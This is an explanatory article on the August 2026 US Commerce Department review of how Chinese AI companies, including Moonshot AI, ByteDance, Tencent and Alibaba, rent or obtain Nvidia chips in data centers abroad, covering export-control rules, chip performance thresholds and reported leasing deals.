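# The August 2026 US review of how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips abroad

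## What the United States controls, and what renting a chip means

On August 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that enforcement staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, were mapping how Chinese AI companies get access to advanced Nvidia chips outside China. The staff were looking at both smuggling and rental, in which a Chinese company pays a data center abroad for time on chips that it never receives, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays Bloomberg's report. The review began days after a White House official accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand. The export rules did not clearly cover rental at that point. Since November 19, 2026,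 a new BIS rule has required a license for advanced chips that will go into data centers supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, though the rule's scope and legal basis are in dispute.

### The agency and its regulations

A regulation last amended in 2007 divides the Bureau of Industry and Security's work that affects the public between two units, each under an assistant secretary. Export Administration develops and carries out the policies and regulations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Export Administration (EA)*, and handles license applications. Export Enforcement investigates violations. The bureau's leadership page still listed both units in May 2026, along with a separate office for information and communications technology.

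The August review came from the enforcement half of BIS. Its staff could pursue smuggled servers under existing powers, but they could not write a new rule about rentals. They could also work abroad under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department investigate in other countries, check buyers before granting licenses, and verify afterwards that the goods are where they should be. BIS officials are supposed to respect the host country's laws as far as possible when working there.

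The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines their scope, which covers everything inside the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made items that contain US components or derive from US technology. That last category matters for Nvidia, which designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. An advanced Nvidia chip can sit in a Thai data center for years and still be subject to the EAR. A license is needed only if another provision requires one, and much of the argument over rentals is about whether any provision did.

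The EAR regulate exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). Sending a server from Texas to a buyer in Malaysia is an export. If the buyer ships it on to Thailand, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS defines a transfer (in-country) as "a change in end use or end user" within the same country, so one can occur without a sale. For example, a second company in Thailand might take over the server, or the first company might use it for a different purpose.

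These rules cover more than physical shipments. Sending controlled software abroad over a network is an export, and so is showing controlled source code to a foreigner in California. A software key needed to run controlled hardware has the same classification as the hardware. Rentals were harder to cover because the customer mostly sends and receives its own data, code and results over the network, while the controlled chip stays in its rack. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had therefore treated cloud computing largely as a service, not as an export of the machine.

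### Who needs a license

A license is permission from BIS for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Whether a company needs one can depend on the item, the destination country, the parties involved and how they will use the item. A license requirement based on the item's use is called an end-use control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches a review policy to each license requirement, which affects an applicant's chance of getting the license. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS (2023) adopted a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to Macau or to countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under a US arms embargo. China is among them, and for export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

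BIS justified the controls on military grounds in its 2023 rule, writing that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. These reasons concern what someone can compute with a chip, so they apply equally to a chip in Beijing and to one in Malaysia that engineers in Beijing operate. This is the main argument for regulating remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network.

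Under the 2023 rule's headquarters test, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the server is going. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader chip rule from January 2025, and some companies wondered whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the test still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the chips concerned included Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin processors, and that the guidance suggested some might already have reached Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

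Before the November rule, by contrast, a Malaysian or Thai company with no Chinese parent could generally buy the chips without a license and then look for customers. In that rule, BIS added a license requirement for shipments to the two countries.

BIS may also approve some chip exports to China. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications case by case for exports from the United States of somewhat less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) prints in full, are unusual. A third-party laboratory must test every shipment, and the company receiving the chips must verify who its customers are, known as know-your-customer checks, so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS was therefore already restricting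 remote access before November in one setting, where it could make the restriction a condition of a license. It could not impose that condition on a data center that had never needed a license.

The Entity List names foreign parties that the US government believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Sending a listed party an item covered by its entry requires a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security most often reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) confirm that US companies may still deal with a listed party, although the bureau regards any such dealing as a red flag. The FAQs also confirm that the list governs only exports, reexports and transfers of items subject to the EAR. The list is therefore hard to apply to a service that involves none of those three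 acts.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or country for which it was not authorized. The typical suspicion is that a server is lawfully shipped to a company in Southeast Asia and then moved to China, which is a violation. Rental can give a Chinese user much the same benefit while the server stays at its documented location, so an inspector who counts servers will catch diversion but miss rental.

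### The GB300, and how the government measures a chip

The GB300 is an assembly that joins a general-purpose processor, which Nvidia calls Grace, to two AI chips of the Blackwell generation. Nvidia also sells a rack that links 72 of these AI chips closely enough to work almost as a single machine. Under the presumption of denial, US rules in effect bar Chinese companies from buying the GB300, and in 2025 President Trump ruled out selling advanced Blackwell chips to China.

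One such assembly would be of little use to a company like Moonshot. To train a model, engineers adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior, by repeatedly running huge amounts of text through it. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, but a single chip would need lifetimes to finish it. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results continually. The January 2025 rule was partly about access to these large clusters, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per answer, but the total grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each request. A company short of chips may be unable to serve even an excellent model to many people.

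To decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely, the US government uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The October 2023 rule gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is the number of operations per second that a manufacturer advertises. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels this advantage. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, and so does 300 trillion at 16 bits. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled. Some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 are also controlled if their performance is high enough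 relative to their silicon area.

Nvidia's H100, a chip of the generation before Blackwell, makes a good worked case. For the version that goes into large servers, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. This figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations, and BIS does not count it. Without sparsity the speed is half as great, 1,979 trillion. Then:

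1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, the H100 runs half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so the result is again 15,832. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. One H100 is therefore at more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H200 has more memory but the same advertised computing speed, so it falls under the 21,000 ceiling that BIS set for the January 2026 case-by-case path.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. TPP has two limits that matter for rentals. It is a theoretical peak based on the manufacturer's claims, and chips run slower in real work. It also measures speed rather than the amount of work done, so a server has the same TPP whether a customer rents it for an afternoon or for three years.

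### Buying, leasing and renting by the hour

A Chinese AI company that wants the use of these chips outside China can try to buy servers, lease a whole cluster or rent chips by the hour. Real contracts blur the lines, but the basic arrangements look like this:

| | Buying a server | Leasing a whole cluster | Renting by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The AI company | The data center company or its financiers | The cloud company or its supplier |
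| Who holds them | The AI company, or a data center that houses them for it | The data center | The data center |
| Who runs the work | The AI company | The AI company, as sole user for months or years | The AI company, on whatever machines the provider assigns |
| What crosses a border | The server, and later data | Data, code and results | Data, code and results |

If a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary buys a GB300 server, the seller needs a license even if the server never enters China. Of the two parts of the accusation against Moonshot, acquiring servers without a license would violate these well-settled rules, but using somebody else's chips in Thailand might have been lawful in August 2026.

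Hourly rental is at the other extreme. The customer opens an account, sends a job to the provider and pays for the time. The Next Web describes the chips as staying where they are while only the workloads cross the border. Other customers may have used the same chips earlier that day.

Leasing a cluster is harder to classify. It is formally a rental, since the data center company keeps the title and the hardware. But one customer may take every chip in the building for years, choose the software and have the site built to its needs, which gives it most of what an owner has. BIS defines an in-country transfer by a change of end user or end use and doesn't mention ownership, so it is at least an open question whether such a tenant has become the end user. BIS made a claim in November about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely, but lawyers at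 Morrison Foerster call that claim "contestable."

The valuable product of a training run is the file of weights, which an engineer can copy to China over an ordinary connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a classification for certain model weights in its January 2025 rule, and in April 2026 its *Part 734* still extended the EAR to weights of that class that a company had produced abroad on controlled chips. But BIS had declined to enforce that rule since May 2025, and it deleted the classification in November 2026.

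## The accusation against Moonshot AI and the review that followed

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights on July 27, after which anyone could download and run it. According to most accounts, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, gives 2.7 trillion, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, another large Chinese model. Gordon also calls K3 the largest open-weight language model available.

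In Moonshot's published test results, K3 consistently ranked in the top three. The company called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model on wide release. According to Gordon, Moonshot also claimed that K3 substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Quartz reports that Moonshot ranked K3 behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in overall capability. The two claims may refer to different tests or different versions of GPT-5.6. Moonshot made all of these measurements itself, though K3 also climbed public leaderboards within about a week, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

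Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as K3 until early 2027, because US export controls were supposed to make one hard to build. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in 2026 that the company could not simply add computing power and had worked on efficiency instead. K3's strength could mean that Moonshot had become very efficient, that it had more chips than US rules were meant to allow, or both.

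The political reaction took less than a week. On July 20, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on all open-source Chinese models, though officials soon distanced themselves from it, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine leading Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions on their makers. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in a post on X that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had obtained Nvidia's GB300 chips. The same day, Bessent posted that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to a Reuters report in The Standard,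 a Hong Kong newspaper.

Neither Kratsios nor Bessent runs the agency that enforces export controls. Kratsios's office advises the president, and an accusation from it has no legal effect. Bessent could not have added Moonshot to the Entity List on his own. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, makes that decision. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains this in its account of a later case.

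In the week of the Kratsios post, a BIS spokesperson told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips. An administration official described discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary. On August 7, Bloomberg reported that BIS enforcement staff had begun a review a few days after the post. The investigation and the review may be the same effort, though they sound different. Investigators normally try to establish whether a particular company broke the rules, while Bloomberg described something closer to a survey.

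### What Kratsios alleged

Kratsios wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that the purpose was "likely to train its AI models". Acquiring the servers would have quite different legal consequences from accessing the chips in Thailand.

An unlicensed purchase of GB300 servers would have breached the export rules wherever the servers were located. But Kratsios did not name the seller or say when and where the servers were acquired, or how many there were. The word "acquired" could equally describe getting a few servers for testing or a cluster of thousands of chips, and could loosely describe a long lease.

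The claim about Thailand might describe a lawful rental from a Thai company. Investigators would have to know how the company got the chips and what it had agreed with its customer to find a violation. Kratsios did not name that company either.

Press reports soon blurred the two claims. In the Reuters account, Moonshot acquired the servers and then used them in Thailand, so the Thai site would have held Moonshot's own hardware. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, distinguishes the Blackwell systems that Moonshot bought from the time it rented on foreign clouds. Ferreira's reading fits Kratsios's wording a little better, since he mentioned GB300s twice and connected only the second mention to Thailand. Part of the conduct may have been lawful on Ferreira's reading, while all of it would probably be a violation on the Reuters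 reading.

Kratsios was also more cautious about training than many of the headlines. His post used the word "likely" and referred to Moonshot's "AI models" in general, while Ferreira's headline and the Quartz report both tied the chips to K3. The word "likely" suggests that officials had information about the machines and inferred what Moonshot did with them.

Kratsios published no evidence, as The Next Web noted at the time. Officials often can't show what they know without revealing how they learned it, so the lack of published evidence is not a reason to think the claim false, but it does mean that outsiders can't tell whether the accusation is well documented or a guess. A senior administration official had made a similar claim in February, saying that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. In its August article on the review, The Next Web concluded that K3 showed Chinese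 firms could still access Blackwell chips by completely legal means. That would follow only if Moonshot had trained K3 on lawfully rented Blackwell chips, which nobody has shown publicly.

The accusation about Fable concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models, which let it switch between methods of access to avoid detection. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The main objection to the accusation is that the dates do not fit. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Fable 5 and K3 came out so close together that AI researchers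 disagreed about whether Moonshot could have used Fable to train K3. The US government had also temporarily restricted Fable about a month before K3 appeared. The objection is strong if the claim is that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers from the start, because the main training run of such a large model takes months. It is much weaker if Moonshot used Fable only in the last stage of training, which needs less data and time. Anthropic's February complaint, even if correct, does not settle the question because it concerns earlier models. The distillation accusation is also separate from the question of chips, because a company can distill a rival's model on hardware it is entitled to use.

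### The replies

Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked for comment on the post. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded through its spokesperson, Liu Chang, who called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respects intellectual property protections.

China's Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer, available in English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The spokesperson said that the US accusations "lack any actual evidence" and ignored the very short interval between US and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, yet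 argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. The ministry also threatened to take all necessary measures against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

The reporter asked about distillation, and the ministry's spokesperson addressed only that, without mentioning Nvidia, the GB300 or Thailand. The embassy's blanket denial is therefore the closest the Chinese government has come to responding about the chips.

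Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the post. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called open models like Kimi "excellent" and argued that shutting China out would only push it to build its own chips and software. The company has also blamed export controls for the loss of the Chinese market and warned that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". These policy arguments don't settle whether Moonshot had GB300s. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since demand from Chinese tenants is a large part of why data centers in Southeast Asia buy its chips.

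### What the review was looking for

According to The Next Web's account of the Bloomberg report, the enforcement staff were compiling one list of countries where black markets physically move restricted Nvidia chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use such chips remotely.

Compiling the black-market list is ordinary work for an enforcement office. Smuggling is illegal, and investigators who know which countries it runs through can look more closely at the resellers and freight companies there. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have already reached China.

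The list of countries with remote access was odder, since remote access was not itself illegal. An enforcement office might still want such a list because illegal arrangements can hide among legal ones. A data center whose servers belong to a Chinese company looks much the same from outside as one that rents out its own servers by the hour, so investigators need to know where the rentals are before they can pick out the suspicious ones.

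Officials might also have wanted the list to help write new rules, such as the license requirement for Malaysia and Thailand that BIS introduced in November. It is not publicly known whether they used it that way.

Countries are also much easier to identify than companies. The Next Web reports that chip buyers rarely name their Chinese clients, and that the clients avoid open ties to the buyers even where the arrangement is legal. BIS could therefore learn that a country had a lot of this business long before it could identify the customers.

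Bloomberg also reported that Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. If that is right, the accusation did not come from a BIS investigation. Kratsios may have had good information from another source, such as an intelligence agency or a company. But the agency with the power to test the accusation began its review only after the White House had made it public. The review seems to have been partly a reaction to the accusation, so the fact that it began does not confirm the accusation. Going public first also warns the people whose records investigators will want to see.

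The account of the two lists and the lack of coordination comes only from Bloomberg. The BIS spokesperson who spoke to The Information confirmed only that the bureau was investigating Chinese firms' access to chips. BIS has not published either list or said how many countries are on them, how it defined remote access, or whether the exercise is finished. The government has not disclosed which Thai company Kratsios meant, how many GB300s were involved, or what the accusation was based on.

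### How BIS enforcement staff work

BIS has disclosed little about its methods in the review, but a case it made public in November gives some idea of how it investigates. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The investigation began in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, Nvidia put the company on an internal list of customers it would not sell to. That month, US and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

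These methods work better for investigating diversion than rental. Nvidia can tell investigators who bought a server, at least if it was sold through known distributors, but it often won't know who is logged in to the server a year later. BIS would need contracts, invoices or access logs to establish what Moonshot used in Thailand. Foreign companies hold most of these records, and BIS has to work with the host government to get them.

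A listing requires less proof than a prosecution. BIS justified the Megaspeed listings by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny points out that the bureau did not say diversion had occurred. BIS could presumably list Moonshot on similar grounds without proving what Kratsios alleged. The Information describes one way this could happen, in which BIS concludes that Moonshot used US chips to improperly train its models on a US lab's models.

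A listing would have a limited effect on Moonshot, though. The company already needs a license for advanced chips. An entry like Megaspeed's would extend that requirement to every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary software and equipment, with a presumption of denial, but it would do little to restrict chip rentals. It also could not recall K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to release publicly.

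Treasury sanctions of the kind Bessent threatened would make it harder for Moonshot to raise money. In July, the company was in talks to raise capital at a valuation of up to $50 billion and was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong. Losing American investors could therefore hurt it more than losing access to American goods.

### What has happened to Moonshot since

By early December 2026, the US government had announced no findings about Moonshot's chips and no charges against the company, and had not put it on the Entity List.

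On October 19, the State Department did impose sanctions over stolen AI technology, but on five Chinese firms other than Moonshot. The firms were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets, according to an Associated Press report, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The sanctions were based on a 2022 law against the theft of American intellectual property. According to a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, titled *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), OFAC froze the property of investment funds linked to one of the five, prohibited almost all transactions with them, and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The government could presumably try to use the same law against Moonshot, though in Ding's case prosecutors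 had already presented their evidence to a jury.

The November additions to the Entity List did not include Moonshot either, but little can be concluded from this. The inquiry into Moonshot was only four months old, and about two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the listing. Listing a prominent Chinese AI company is also a diplomatic decision, and Beijing had threatened to respond.

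Journalists have found more about Moonshot's chips than the government has published. On November 10, Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a deal, signed in August, in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, the AI chip that the GB300 combines with a Grace processor (summarized in Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers were in Qingyang, a city in western China. The rental was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.

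The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It had borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to buy them, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as collateral. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It is unclear how that company obtained the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export license for them. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers, and Super Micro, which made the servers, said it did no business with those firms.

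Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Whoever changed them may have been correcting an error or hiding a connection.

Even if the documents are genuine, they do not confirm what Kratsios wrote in July. Moonshot signed the deal after releasing K3, so it could not have trained K3 under this contract. The servers were also in China, not Thailand. Servers of this kind usually hold eight AI chips each, which would make 256 in all, far fewer than a developer would want for training a model of K3's size. The documents would show that Moonshot was willing to pay a very high price for restricted chips inside China, and that smuggling and rental can be parts of one transaction, in which one company brings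 the servers into the country without a license and another rents them. Such a deal belongs with the black markets on BIS's first list, even though the AI company never buys a chip.

Two other reports about remote access abroad make the claim about Thailand more plausible but don't confirm it. On November 6, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.) US law did not restrict such a deal at the time. Later that month, after BIS announced its new rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If that report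 is right, Moonshot was still arranging to use Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia months after the White House accused it of doing so, and gave up this deal only when the rules changed.

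## How Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad

The Indonesian deal that Moonshot reportedly dropped was small for this market. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba all use Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, according to press reports. One of the best-known cases is ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore with servers in Malaysia.

### One rental from start to finish

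A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. Aolani has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. In March 2026, the Journal described a much larger plan for about 500 Blackwell racks with 72 AI chips each, or about 36,000 chips. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Reuters (Tanna and Christy) could not immediately verify it.

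The operator first orders servers. Aolani was to get them from Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips. The order would cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani then operated only about $100 million worth of hardware. The first payments had reportedly been made, but it was unclear who was paying, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. A company of Aolani's size could hardly place such an order without a customer lined up, so the operator almost certainly knows its main user before the servers ship.

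Lenders may also know who is renting the chips. A $105 million loan agreement, with Macquarie Bank as agent, financed 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a data center in Glomfjord, Norway, and it lists the customer's cloud contract by name. Nvidia's finance and compliance teams also vet each cloud partner before it can receive chips. They vet Aolani rather than ByteDance, but Nvidia may well learn more. In September, Aolani (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia that includes revenue sharing and credit support, which gives Nvidia a stake in the rent and good reason to ask who is paying it.

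The servers then go to Malaysia, where the operator installs them. The shipping papers only need to name the seller and the buyer, so customs officers would see Aolani's name and have no reason to learn of ByteDance's involvement. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement to stop traders from moving advanced US chips to other countries, but it doesn't apply to servers that stay where they were installed.

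The most useful record is the capacity contract, in which the operator promises the customer a set number of chips for a set period. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes Chinese customers reserving chips in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. But the customer named in the contract is often a subsidiary. In Norway it was Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singaporean company that the Financial Times identified as a ByteDance subsidiary. Dina (2026) points out in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that ByteDance's name appears in neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus that the operator, the British company Nscale, filed for its share listing. Alibaba reportedly uses a Singaporean shell company to rent its chips in Malaysia. Someone who obtained such a contract might still have to search company registries in several countries to find the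 parent company.

Contracts can also deny customers ownership of the chips. Aolani told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. This supports the view that the chips have never been transferred, even if one customer uses most of them.

Next, the operator gives the customer access over the network. It can log which accounts connect, from which network addresses, and how heavily the chips are used. A provider that rents by the hour also assigns the machines, so it has a record of each job. A tenant with a whole cluster can run its own software and issue its own logins, and in that case the operator may know only that the tenant's machines are busy. The tenant may also have customers of its own. Tencent's cloud division, for instance, might later rent out some of the computing power Tencent is now acquiring. The final user could then be a company the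 operator doesn't know about.

Finally, the customer moves its data in and its trained model out. Most of this happens over the network, although Chinese engineers have reportedly carried suitcases full of storage drives to rented servers. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under 40 minutes. The operator can measure the traffic, but if the customer has encrypted it, the operator can't tell a set of weights from any other large file. No customs office records the transfer. The customer's engineers may be the only people who know which model they trained on the chips.

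### Rental, purchase by a subsidiary, and smuggling

News reports often say that a Chinese company "obtained" or "accessed" restricted chips, but either word could describe any of three routes. In a rental like Aolani's, an independent company owns the chips and keeps them outside China.

A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy the servers. The chips stay abroad, but the Chinese group owns them and doesn't have to rent from another company. Some Chinese AI firms bought chips this way through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). BIS restated in May 2026 that such purchases need a license.

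One source told the newspaper that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The unit is chips in the summary's headline but servers in its text, and each server would usually hold eight or more chips. Even if the figure means chips, this route would be comparable in size to the whole rental market, and a single anonymous guess is weak evidence for something so large.

Large Chinese investments in foreign data centers do not show that a subsidiary bought advanced chips. In 2026, Thailand approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) to add servers in the country, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). ByteDance could fill the site with ordinary servers, Chinese chips or leased hardware.

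Of the three routes, only smuggling brings the hardware into China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. No court has convicted the defendants.

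Unlike rentals, smuggled servers can leave traces in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is suggestive, but two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons.

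The same data center can be used for both rental and smuggling. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had shipped to China from data centers in Southeast Asia. If so, an inspection before the chips were shipped out would have found none missing. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diversion, also gives Alibaba remote access to chips in Malaysia.

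### Which companies rent, and on what evidence

The largest reported arrangements involve ByteDance and Tencent:

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Status when reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | H100 servers, number unknown | Leased since February 2025 | Wall Street Journal |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Planned (March 2026) | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
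| ByteDance | A data center in Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200 | In talks | Wall Street Journal |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200 | In use | Loan agreement naming Spring; Financial Times |
| Tencent | Oracle, several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, model not named | Five-year lease, signed in 2026 | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200 | Deal struck in December 2025 | Carnegie Endowment |
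| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Planned (December 2026) | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Malaysia | Number unknown | In use (August 2026) | Documents reviewed by Bloomberg |

The Norwegian rental is the best documented, because the contract, the chips and the location all appear in a document filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer, which the prospectus does not name, provided 52% of its $140.6 million in revenue, or about $73 million. If that customer was still ByteDance, it paid Nscale about three times as much in those six months as in all of 2025.

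On December 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers. The figure comes from unnamed sources, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The deals are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Tencent still only plans to use the chips in Indonesia, and talks with Alibaba had not led to a final agreement. ByteDance already uses Nscale's data centers in Iceland and Norway, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026). It is unclear whether the reported 6,000 GB300s are assemblies or individual chips. Each assembly contains two AI chips, so the total could be 6,000 or 12,000 chips.

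Tencent's lease from Oracle is much bigger, at about $7 billion over five years with some 30% paid upfront, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). Oracle is American, and Osawa and Holmes had earlier reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, the use of Nvidia chips outside China. US officials can question an American cloud company far more easily than a foreign one with a Cayman Islands parent, but neither kind discloses much to the public. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would give a figure.

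Less is known about Alibaba's rentals. TechSpot and the Carnegie Endowment both say Alibaba and ByteDance train recent models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but neither gives a chip count for Alibaba. Smaller companies also rent chips, including INF Tech, one of the few companies whose chip count ChinaTalk considers confirmed.

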